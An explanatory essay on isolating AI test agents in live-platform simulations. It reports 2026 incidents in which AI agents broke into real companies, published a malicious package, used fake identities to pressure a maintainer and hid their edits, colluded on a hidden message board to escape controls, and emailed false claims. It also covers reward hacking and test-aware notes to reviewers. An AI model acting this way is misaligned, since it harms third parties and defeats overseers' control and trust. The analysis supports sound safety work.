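Some outbound paths lead to the company's own staff. If a test agent reports a harmful post, a human reviewer may have to judge it. A test complaint may take up a support worker's time, and a simulated fault may wake an engineer at night. None of these people are users here, so a promise to protect real users doesn't clearly cover them. They can also pass the effect on, for example if a reviewer mistakes a simulated threat for a real one and calls the police.

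Meta's ALPACAS, a tool that Tuli and colleagues built to derive tests from production logs, uses a test agent in place of the human reviewer. When another agent's report reaches the real review pipeline, the test checks that the pipeline creates a review job. The reviewer agent then gives the decision that the human reviewer made in the logged case, and the test checks that the platform takes the same actions as it did then, such as deleting the post or restricting the account.

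The method produced 39 reliable tests and also found bugs in the review systems, including faults in logging, startup and updates.

ALPACAS replaces only a small part of the process, the reviewer's work of looking at the post and judging it. The reporting, the creation of the job and the enforcement all run on production code. If the stand-in for the reviewer answers through a direct call, as WW's agents did in 2020, the test won't reveal that a video has stopped playing on the reviewer's screen.

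Tuli and colleagues assume that human reviewers identify violations accurately, so a mistaken past decision could become part of a test. Each test also covers only one call to the review tools, which was enough for 80% of production cases in July 2022 but leaves out those that need several. The filtering may have made the gaps worse, because they point out that it tends to discard tests of the least predictable parts of the system.

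Isolation depends most on the pipeline assigning the job to an agent instead of a person. Tuli and colleagues don't describe how it does this. If it relies on a test mark and the mark gets lost, a human reviewer will receive an invented case. One such case would waste a few minutes, but ALPACAS ran up to 100 candidate tests at a time, so a single fault could send reviewers many invented cases.

### Agents with open internet access

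In AI Village, an experiment the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025, AI agents pursue open-ended goals together on the real internet. Each agent has its own computer and a Google account with email. The experiment shows what agents can do when their outbound paths are open, although it isn't a WES, because it doesn't simulate a platform's users.

In late 2025 Sage asked the agents to reduce global poverty and later to create a popular puzzle game. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of them contained false claims. For example, the charity Heifer International declined to use a benefits tool that the agents had built, but one agent later told other organisations that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world.

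Only a few dozen emails reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. These errors were an unreliable safeguard, since a better agent would find the right addresses.

On 25 December, when the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness, Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank well-known programmers by email, among them Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode from the project's public logs. The agent found Pike's address through a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and emailed him about six minutes after logging the discovery. Its log lists two other programmers it had emailed earlier that morning. Pike responded furiously on social media, and press coverage included Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agents’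 Unsolicited Act of Kindness*.

Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied to Willison that the team had now instructed the agents not to send unsolicited emails. He admitted they probably should have done so when the agents began emailing charities. He also defended giving the agents email accounts, saying the project aims to find out how well they perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event.

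Willison at first thought that the team should have disabled the accounts instead of relying on an instruction. He then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free email elsewhere. To prevent that, the team would have to restrict network access. AI Village could block outbound traffic by default, since the agents' computers don't serve anyone else, but this would end much of the experiment. If the team instead allowed only approved sites, and included GitHub so that agents could store their code, the agents might still be able to post comments on strangers' projects.

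The AI Village team later added human review. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that agents must request approval before they contact real people or post on websites meant for people. Agents submit the recipient and the text, and the team approves the request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. The team introduced this rule because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents don't need approval to reply to someone who contacted them first, or to contact AI agents outside the project.

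This rule is better than the previous one, but it still seems to depend on the agents' cooperation. The agents learn the rule from their instructions, and if the team denies a request, a prompt tells the agent not to go ahead. An agent that ignored the prompt would still have access to its email account.

To enforce the rule, the team could have the mail server hold every outgoing message until a person releases it, and block access to other mail services. This would give email something like Railway's delay, but before the message leaves instead of after. It would be practical at AI Village's scale, since 300 emails in two weeks is about 30 per working day, which one person could read. A platform whose agents sent 100,000 messages a day would need a stub, because nobody could read them all.

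## Shared metrics, learning systems and capacity

A test agent can affect real users without contacting them. Its activity may enter the metrics a company uses to run its platform, or the data that trains the platform's rankings and spam filters. It also uses server capacity that real users need. Stubs and recipient checks don't prevent these effects, which can occur even when the agent does exactly what its engineers intended.

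### Agent activity in the metrics

Companies monitor their platforms with dashboards, which chart figures such as messages sent per user, and with alarms that alert an engineer when a figure moves too far. They also run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a feature by showing each to a randomly chosen group of users. All of these can mislead if test agents appear in the logs as real users.

The size of the error depends on how many agents there are and how differently they behave:

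$$m = (1 - s)\,u + s\,a$$

The mean the company observes is $m = (1 - s)u + sa$, where $u$ is the users' mean, $a$ is the agents' mean, and $s$ is the agents' share of the accounts. Suppose users send 10 messages a day, agents send 100, and 1% of accounts are agents. The observed mean is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.9, which is 9% higher than the users' mean.

Engineers mostly watch for changes, so a constant error might do little harm. But the error changes when a simulation starts or stops. If a bug cuts users' messages by 8% on the day a simulation starts, the mean with simulated accounts included is 10.1, slightly above its usual 10, and no alarm goes off. If there is no bug, the mean for active accounts drops by about 8% when the simulation ends and its accounts go quiet, and an engineer may look for a bug that doesn't exist.

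WW is especially vulnerable to this problem because it detects some social bugs through drops in the number of messages. Meta therefore needs to count agents' and users' messages separately, using the agents' count to test a change before release and the users' count to notice faults afterwards.

A/B tests can go wrong even more easily. Engineers who want to simulate a new feature may give it to all their agents. If agents then make up 1% of the group with the feature and none of the control group, the feature appears to raise messaging by 9% even if it has no effect on it.

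Spreading the agents evenly between the test groups removes that bias but adds noise. If users' daily message counts have a standard deviation of 10, their variance is 100. If agents that each send 100 messages a day make up 1% of accounts, the variance rises to about 179, so the A/B test needs roughly 80% more accounts to detect the same effect.

Load tests can also distort business decisions. Zhou's *Constructing a Comprehensive Stress Testing System for Double 11* gives the example of a test that sends a lot of traffic from one region. Analysts who see the traffic in the logs may conclude that the region has become important and make the wrong decision.

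#### Guessing which accounts are bots

Outside bots already distort experiments. Optimizely, which sells A/B-testing software, says bots and implementation errors are the most common reasons experiment groups differ from their planned sizes. Companies can filter out accounts that behave like bots, but this may remove real people too.

Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on its news site MSN, where a team increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16. Engagement appeared to fall because some users engaged so much with the longer display that the bot filter removed them from the analysis. After the team corrected this, they found that the longer display had increased engagement.

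A company knows which accounts belong to its own agents because it created them, so it only has to make the logging code use that information.

### Gatekeepers and configurators

Facebook kept test records out of its production logs with gatekeepers and configurators, settings that production code checks while it runs. When a user or agent sends a message, the logging code checks whether the account is a test account. If it is, the record goes to a separate log instead of the production log.

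The drawback is that production code has to check whether a user is a test agent. Each check sends agents down a separate path, so the simulation can't find faults on the path that real users take. For example, Ahlgren and colleagues list breakages in data pipelines among the social bugs that WW should help to catch. If the agents' records leave the production pipeline at the first step, a fault at a later step won't affect them.

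Engineers could instead keep the agents' records in the production pipeline, marked as test data, and exclude them only when calculating the final figures. This tests more of the real code, but every analyst has to remember to apply the filter, and the records have to keep their marks. If 3.9% of the agents' messages lost their marks, as in the earlier 40-step example, the reported mean would be about 10.04 instead of 10. That error is small enough for most dashboards, so filtering at the end seems worth the risk for ordinary metrics, though not for anything that sends a message.

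Load tests involve a similar compromise. Meta's load-testing platform, ServiceLab, requires engineers to modify a service before testing it if the test could cause side effects in production, according to nowhere null's *Meta ServiceLab* (2025), a personal blog post.

The settings can also be wrong. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015) describes thousands of engineers updating the site's configuration thousands of times a day and identifies configuration errors as a major source of outages. An error in the setting that separates the logs might not cause an outage, so it could go unnoticed for longer.

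Ahlgren and colleagues suggest that software could search for better combinations of these settings. As with the mechanism layer, the software must not be able to change the isolation settings. Otherwise, in the example above, a program rewarded for raising messages per user could gain 9% just by counting the agents as users.

### AI shoppers on Amazon

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AgentA/B*, sent AI shoppers to the live Amazon website to see whether they could help evaluate a new design. Their system generated 100,000 fictional customers and picked 1,000 of them at random. Each agent received a customer's age, income and habits, and a shopping task such as finding a smart speaker for less than $40. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose each action from a short list: search, open a product, apply a filter, buy or stop. Each session had a limit of 20 actions.

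Half the agents saw Amazon's usual panel of search filters, and the others saw a shorter panel without the filters that had little to do with their search. A parallel test involved 2 million real Amazon customers.

The shorter panel did better in both tests, but the evidence from the agents was weak. About 414 of the 500 agents with the shorter panel bought something, against about 404 of the others. Wang, Cui and colleagues report a statistically significant difference, but a standard significance test on these counts doesn't support that, and chance could easily produce a gap of ten.

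The agents controlled ordinary Chrome browsers running without a visible window on 16 machines, so Amazon's servers would have received much the same searches and clicks as from human shoppers. The agents' invented biographies and reasoning stayed in the research team's logs, which Amazon could not see.

Amazon presumably knew about the experiment, since several team members worked there and the team could change the filter panel. But Wang, Cui and colleagues don't describe marking the sessions as tests or removing them from Amazon's figures, though Amazon may have done so. If it didn't, the visits would have counted in Amazon's metrics and possibly in those of the sellers whose products the agents opened.

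The simulations could have affected advertisers too. The system removed advertisements from the page descriptions it gave the agent, but only after the browser had loaded each page. Amazon may therefore have counted advertisements as shown even though the agent never received them. Purchases were probably less of a problem, because a session could end successfully when the agent reached a purchase page, before any payment.

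Counting the 500 agents in each group together with about a million people would have barely changed Amazon's overall figures. Agents would have made up 0.05% of the total, and the proportion of shoppers who bought something could have moved by at most 0.05 percentage points. The effect on an individual seller could be much larger. If 50 people and 20 agents look at a particular telescope filter in a day, agents make up 29% of that day's visitors.

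Wang, Cui and colleagues present such simulations as a risk-free way to try out designs. The simulations do keep real customers from seeing a bad design, but the live site's metrics still need protection.

*SimGym* (2026) describes a later system with stronger evidence that AI shoppers can predict human behaviour. Its agents browsed variants of live online shops, and their results agreed well with the effects of 50 real design changes on human shoppers' add-to-basket rates. The same precaution applies, because agents' visits make up a larger share of the traffic in a small shop.

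### Systems that learn from the logs

A person reading a dashboard may notice an odd figure, but recommendation systems and spam filters process too many records for anyone to check, and they apply what they learn to every user.

Suppose a platform recommends pages based on how often the same people follow them. Of the 60 people who follow a gardening page, 6 also follow a cycling page. If 100 agents then follow both, the share of the gardening page's followers who also follow the cycling page rises from 10% to 66%, and the platform may start recommending cycling to gardeners. If this changes a real user's recommendations, the agents have interfered with that user.

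Agents confined to a synthetic population couldn't do this, because they would follow only one another's pages. But a learning system also picks up general patterns. For example, a spam filter might learn that a message asking for money is probably legitimate if the recipient replies. The targets in WW's scam simulation reply to scammers because engineers programmed them to imitate likely victims. A filter trained on those conversations could become more lenient towards real scammers, even though no agent had contacted a real user.

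Nobody appears to have published a measurement of test agents contaminating a live learning system. The closest evidence comes from offline experiments and theory.

*EchoTrace* (2026) reports what happens when interactions generated by large language models repeatedly enter a recommendation system's data. In one test on film ratings, the system's recall, the share of relevant items it recommended, fell by up to 6.19% as the number of rounds rose from one to five. When the data contained only generated interactions, a generated item influenced the system more than any other item in the user's history for 86% to 92% of users. Mixing in real interactions reduced this share to between 45% and 65%.

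This is good evidence that such contamination can happen, but the generated share was far higher than test agents would normally reach. The experiment can't show whether 1% of accounts would have a noticeable effect.

*LLM Biases* (2026) shows theoretically that a recommendation system repeatedly retrained on logs shaped by AI agents reproduces and amplifies the agents' patterns, and that the long-run variety of its recommendations depends on the share of the data that reflects real users' own preferences. The result concerns agents that act on behalf of customers, but a training program can't distinguish them from unmarked test agents.

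There is also evidence that AI agents leave different patterns from people. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tested nine recommendation methods on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Recommending the most popular forums worked better than some methods that try to learn each user's tastes, and descriptions of the agents' personas didn't help predict their behavior. Li and colleagues suggest that agents could pollute the training data of platforms built for people, and that those platforms should exclude them. This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't measure any such pollution.

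Keeping agents away from the learning systems altogether would defeat part of the purpose of a WES, since a marked change in a classifier's results is one of the faults WW is used to find. It is better for the systems to respond to agents as they would to anyone, but not learn from them. If a system retrains every night, engineers can remove the agents' records beforehand. If it updates after every click, removing records from the log is too late, so the update step has to check whether the account belongs to an agent.

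Sometimes engineers want a system to learn from test agents. Facebook was using WW to improve its detection of people who break its rules, and simulated scammers could supply examples. Engineers can put those examples in a separate training set and check how a filter trained with them treats real messages before releasing it.

*Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins* describes WW as both contributing to and drawing from the platform's behaviour. If engineers train new agents on production logs that include earlier agents' activity, the new agents will partly imitate the old ones and behave less like people.

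### Using up the platform's capacity

Even a modest number of agent requests can badly slow a busy server. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and a single server handles them one at a time, the average response time is

$$t = \frac{1}{c - \lambda_R - \lambda_B}$$

Here $c$ is the number of requests the server can handle per second, and $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_B$ are the numbers that real users and agents send. If the server can handle 100 requests a second and real users send 80, the agents have this effect:

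| Agent requests per second | Average response time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 milliseconds |
| 3 | 59 milliseconds |
| 10 | 100 milliseconds |
| 15 | 200 milliseconds |
| 19 | 1 second |

The server seems to have room for 20 more requests a second, but if the company accepts only ten milliseconds of extra delay, the agents can send about three a second.

An overload can also spread. Zhang describes how Alibaba prepared for a peak of 142,000 requests a second in its 2016 sale and received more than 160,000. Machines slowed down, customers repeated their searches, and the extra searches slowed the machines further until some shut down. Load balancers, which divide requests among machines, normally respond to such a failure by sending the requests to the remaining machines, which may also fail if they are already full. Real customers caused this overload, but test agents running at the same time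 would have made it worse.

#### Quotas, priorities and timing

A quota caps the resources that agents can use. It has to apply to all agents combined, since 10,000 agents that each send one request a second can do more damage than one agent that sends 100 a second. The mechanism layer can enforce a cap on requests before they reach any other service, so the cap still works if a later service loses the test mark. But a search through millions of posts may use more of the database than 1,000 profile views, so engineers also need caps on database time, connections and places in queues.

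Priority classes let a service handle real users' requests first and drop the agents' requests when it gets too busy. Uber's food-delivery service has a load shedder, a program meant to drop only the lowest-priority requests under heavy load. *Introducing Ballast* (2022) explains that Uber tests it with different mixtures of requests. For a WES, this control depends on the test mark, because a request that has lost its mark would get the same priority as Ann's. Prioritizing requests also can't help once an agent's request has started. If that request has locked a database record that Ann needs, she has to wait for it to finish.

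Running simulations at quiet times leaves more spare capacity. A company that serves one country can run them at night, but a global platform may have no quiet hour. Night-time simulations also won't find faults that appear only under heavy load. Zhou notes that testing during normal business hours requires more technical ability and that some effect on the live business is unavoidable.

#### Stopping before users notice

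*Kraken* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2016) describes how Facebook tests a live system close to its limits by shifting real users' traffic towards particular data centres and monitoring their performance. It creates no simulated requests, so it doesn't add false activity to the metrics.

*Kraken* (2016) also sets out how the system decides when to stop:

1. Kraken starts by increasing the load in steps of about 15%.
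2. Every five minutes, it checks measures of the system's health, including the response time that 99% of requests stay under and the rate of serious errors. Each measure has a fixed limit.
3. As a measure approaches its limit, Kraken cuts the steps to as little as 1%.
4. When any measure reaches its limit, Kraken ends the test.

Early tests stopped at about 70% of the systems' theoretical capacity. After engineers fixed the problems they exposed, later tests routinely exceeded 90%. By 2016 Kraken had been running for three years and had helped Facebook use its hardware over 20% more efficiently. Facebook later extended live load tests to individual services and, according to @Scale's *Live Traffic Load-Testing*, ran 80,000 of them a day.

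Other companies use similar stops. Alibaba ran more than 5,000 tests of individual machines a month and ended them automatically when they crossed preset limits. Zhou gives a 1% error rate as an example. Uber's Ballast, which replays recorded requests, continually adjusts the load and stops when the service reaches a target such as 80% CPU use. A separate watchdog monitors critical alerts, so a problem elsewhere in the company can also affect whether a test continues.

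A WES is easier to stop than Kraken. Kraken's requests come from real people, so Facebook still has to serve them somewhere, and a shift in traffic takes about two minutes to show its effects. A simulation can just stop sending requests. But the agents may have left jobs in queues, and engineers need to be able to cancel those too, or the load will continue after the agents stop.

The automatic stop also has to use metrics from real users' requests alone. Suppose it should act when more than 1% of requests take over three seconds, and 1.5% of real users' requests now do. If the agents send as many requests as the users, and all the agents' requests finish within three seconds, only 0.75% of the combined requests are slow, so the simulation keeps running. The stop should also halt the agents if the real users' metrics stop arriving.

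## When the test agent is a capable AI model

When a request is refused, a scripted test agent logs the refusal and goes on to its next step. A learning agent like those WW used in 2020 tries something else from its list of actions. An agent that runs on a current AI model can do far more, especially if it has its own computer. It can write a program that sends the request another way, look for a key in a neighbouring folder or sign up for an outside service, and it can keep trying for hours. A credential problem was enough to make the PocketOS agent start searching for a more powerful key.

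An agent that plans can also learn from each blocked action and look for a way around the block, so it may find a gap in the isolation in an afternoon when random agents would take months.

No published web-enabled simulation appears to give its agents this much freedom. The AI shoppers on Amazon chose from a short list and stopped after 20 actions. But a company that wants more lifelike simulated users has good reasons to give them a browser, a memory and longer sessions.

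The most detailed evidence about such agents comes from cybersecurity evaluations, in which AI companies test how dangerous a model could be by asking it to break into a practice network. In 2026 several of these evaluations reached real organisations. They ran in separate environments rather than on a live platform's code, and they did not simulate a community of users. The agents had orders to attack, and the developers had switched off safeguards that protect released models, so the rate of harm is a poor guide to how often simulated shoppers would do harm. The mistakes in the set-ups are more relevant, because a WES also depends on assumptions about what its agents can reach or will do. A WES is more exposed in one respect, since its real users are on the same platform as the agents.

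### Real companies that Claude took for props

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access in six, or about one run in 23,500. An engineer who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

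Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret, the "flag", from another machine on the network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose environments Anthropic was using, the machines were online without either company knowing.

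The false statement in the prompt caused much of the harm. Claude mistook the real systems it found for parts of the exercise. Their realistic appearance wasn't enough to show that they were real, because such exercises often include realistic details on purpose.

Irregular had also given one fictional company a name that matched a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

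In another run the intended target was again out of reach, so Claude looked for alternatives. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

In the sixth run, Claude harmed people it had not chosen as targets. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, believing that only the fictional company would install it. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

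Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. It was still trying to reach the third.

The same mistakes could happen in a WES. If 80,000 test accounts have generated names, many will share a name with a real person. If engineers tell an agent to message "Ann Baker" and the search filter fails, the agent may find a real user with that name. The intended test account may also be gone, since Meta retires some test accounts after a fixed number of tests, and a persistent agent may then look for a substitute. Engineers can avoid both problems by giving agents account numbers instead of names and ending the run when a target is missing.

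### How the models reacted to signs that the targets were real

The six runs involved three models, and each reacted differently.

| Model | Runs | Reaction to the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of it |
| Internal research model | 1 | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

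Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, continued in two of its four runs because it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet it was using was fake, partly because it didn't recognise the issuers of the sites' genuine security certificates. It also took the date on the machines, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment, presumably because its training data ended earlier. When automated scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted actors. It had also gone to great trouble to register with PyPI, including looking for a way to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was not an exercise.

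The research model noticed that the machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unrelated to the challenge, and stopped without prompting. Anthropic considers the pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that these were three isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The caution is justified because the models faced different scenarios and clues.

The research model stopped only after the break-in. Stopping that late would not be good enough in a WES, because an agent that realises Ann is real after messaging her has already contacted a real user.

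The first review also missed some test sessions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes a January 2026 case that Anthropic found only after identifying those sessions.

### One contractor and four AI companies

In a similar incident, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model breached another company and changed its internal systems, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. In a statement carried by Shepparton News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. Irregular told Reuters, according to The News, that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had disclosed.

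Google's case became public in September, when Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. According to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, Google said that Gemini had mistaken the three websites for targets within the scope of the test, which Irregular ran in May, and that it stopped in all three cases. OpenAI also had a case involving Irregular. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that a fictional target's name had matched a real domain and that its model had exploited the real website.

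One contractor's environments had let models from four companies out onto the internet. The mechanism layer of a WES is a similar single point of failure, because one wrong setting there affects every agent that uses it. Replacing the model would not have solved the problem in these cases, since even Gemini, which stopped on its own, did so only once it was inside.

### Agents that deceived real people

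The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

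Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos actions occurred in nine runs, or 21%. This probably overstates how often the behaviour would arise independently, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, which left behind accounts and files that later agents found and used.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

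Of the 2026 incidents, this one is the closest to a simulated scam on a social platform. Unlike WW's scammer, AISI's agent was not instructed to deceive anyone. It turned to deception because the task was hard and other people were in the way of a solution. Engineers who simulate shoppers or job applicants therefore can't assume that an agent with a harmless role will behave harmlessly.

AISI gives several explanations. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The prompts also didn't forbid agents from using the internet against other people. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so fixing the prompts might not have prevented all of this behavior.

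### A service that every run could write to

OpenAI's agents had no internet access at first, but in July 2026 they gained it during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the episode to a service inside OpenAI's network.

The service stored software packages so that agents could install what they needed without going online. Agents in different runs could all read from it and write to it. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note there asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and left their own, and agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart came to use the service as a message board. Agents later exploited flaws in the same service to reach the internet.

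Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices. They estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite realising it was out of scope and unethical. The agents gained production credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some agents that found the board declined to take part.

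The messages also changed what agents did. One agent hesitated because its task did not cover harming real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

Engineers who build a WES can't remove the shared service, because the platform itself is a shared service. They can isolate simultaneous simulations from each other, so that a note in one community can't spread to the rest. They can also delete what a run leaves behind before starting the next one, but the history that makes a test account useful may be lost along with an earlier agent's notes. A sensible compromise would be to fill accounts with history from simpler agents and discard what the capable ones write.

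Agents can also use public sites as message boards. Willison describes OpenAI agents that spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, although their web access for a research benchmark was supposedly controlled. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later found that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to its data service. The New York Times reported in October that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. In each case, real users shared a site with someone else's test agents, and the site's owner had no test mark to identify them by.

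#### Tasks with no solution

Many of the agents on the board were working on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym, and before the incident its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

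A simulation can contain impossible tasks by accident. If engineers ask a shopper agent to buy a speaker for less than $40 and the shop's cheapest costs $45, a simple agent runs out of steps, but a persistent one may try to change the price or look for someone else's voucher. Engineers can check that each task has a solution, accept "I couldn't find one" as a valid result, and keep a step limit like the one the Amazon shoppers had.

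### An alert that did not stop the test

OpenAI had a warning in late May, when an internal team noticed the message board and some disallowed internet access. According to the technical report that OpenAI published alongside its summary, a monitoring tool also flagged suspicious network activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

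On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the credentials the agents had obtained and blocked the routes it knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day agents built a new message board. On 11 July, two weeks after the alert, they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation only after another alert on 19 July.

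Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company admits that some should have led to an earlier response. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, so the engineers repaired the service and then restarted tests that gave agents the same reasons to misuse it.

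An automatic stop like Kraken's, which watches response times and errors, would not have helped much. It might have acted on 4 July, when the service failed, but by then the agents had been inside the service for more than a week. A WES needs a second rule that stops the run at any sign that agents have crossed a boundary, even if the platform is running normally. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for its most severe alerts, under which responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

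AISI's security team was faster, ending every run within an hour of noticing unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. But it noticed the traffic through general security monitoring, three days after the first unsanctioned action.

### Operational failure or misalignment

In July Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure by the engineers than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. Claude had followed its instructions under a false belief that Anthropic had given it. It had used an open connection rather than breaking out of a closed one, and none of the transcripts showed it pursuing a goal of its own.

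However, a false belief can't be the whole explanation, because in the transcripts Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 saw that its plan would be wrong if the internet was real, but then accepted weak evidence that it wasn't.

By 31 August Anthropic had combined the two views. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still describes a failure of operational security, but adds two alignment problems. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence so that it can keep believing what suits its task. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do real harm for a narrow goal. Anthropic also maintained that the set-up contributed, and had not yet established how far the models knew they were on the real internet.

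The revised view fits the evidence better. It also fits OpenAI's incident, where the agents had to defeat controls to get out and often recognised that they were acting outside their task.

Training may explain part of the behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated scenarios, some based on the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, more than any comparison model did. The experiment supports the idea that rewards for cheating make a model more reckless, but it can't show that this caused the July incidents. OpenAI reports that some of its own agents received rewards during training after probing systems they had no reason to touch, and that such probing became more common.

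WW's learning agents might also learn to look for gaps in general after exploiting one for a reward. Engineers therefore need to check how an agent earned a reward as well as whether it did.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

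The two readings call for different repairs. If the failure was purely operational, engineers can fix it by closing the connection. If the model was also at fault, another misconfiguration will lead to another incident, so engineers need barriers that hold even when an agent knows it is breaking the rules.

### Why limits should be instructions

After the incidents, Anthropic asked its outside testers to phrase limits as instructions rather than claims about the environment. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" in a prompt instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may turn out to be false.

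A false claim does more harm than no claim, because it changes how an agent interprets what it finds. Suppose an agent comes across a convincing company website. Let $q$ be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the prompt is wrong and the internet is real. Let $f$ be the probability that a sealed test would contain a site this convincing. If a real site always looks convincing, the agent should conclude that the site is real with probability

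$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{convincing}) = \frac{q}{q + (1 - q)f}$$

If the agent initially gives the prompt a 1% chance of being wrong, and half of all sealed tests contain sites this realistic, the chance that the site is real is about 2%. The agent will almost certainly treat it as a prop. If only one sealed test in 100 contained a site this realistic, the chance would be about 50%, and a careful agent would stop to check.

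In a WES, $f$ is close to 1. Test accounts and real accounts run on the same code and appear on the same pages, so Ann's profile looks just as it would if she were simulated. The formula then gives $q$, so the agent learns nothing from seeing her profile. An agent that has read "all users here are simulated" has no reason to doubt that Ann is simulated. That claim is true only while the isolation works, and it makes the agent more dangerous when the isolation fails.

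The instruction "Contact only the accounts on this list" applies whether or not the isolation works. If a search returns an account that isn't on the list, the agent has a reason to leave it alone, and engineers can also instruct the agent to stop and report it. The mechanism layer can enforce the same list.

Anthropic also advises that each prompt state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. AISI did not instruct its agents against using the internet to target people, because earlier experience had not made it clear that they needed that instruction.

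Some evidence suggests that prompts matter. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a released product. These results are preliminary and combine the effects of the prompt and the software, so it is unclear how much the prompt contributed.

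Instructions still can't replace barriers. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were out of bounds but carried on, as in the accidents that Wang and colleagues replicated.

### Agents that suspect a test

Clear limits may make a simulation less realistic. An agent that is allowed to contact only listed accounts can probably guess that it is in a test, and may then behave differently from a real user. The incident reports describe several models that reasoned about being tested, often wrongly.

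In February, while training its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that didn't mention one. The habit had spread from training tasks that did. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove these habits.

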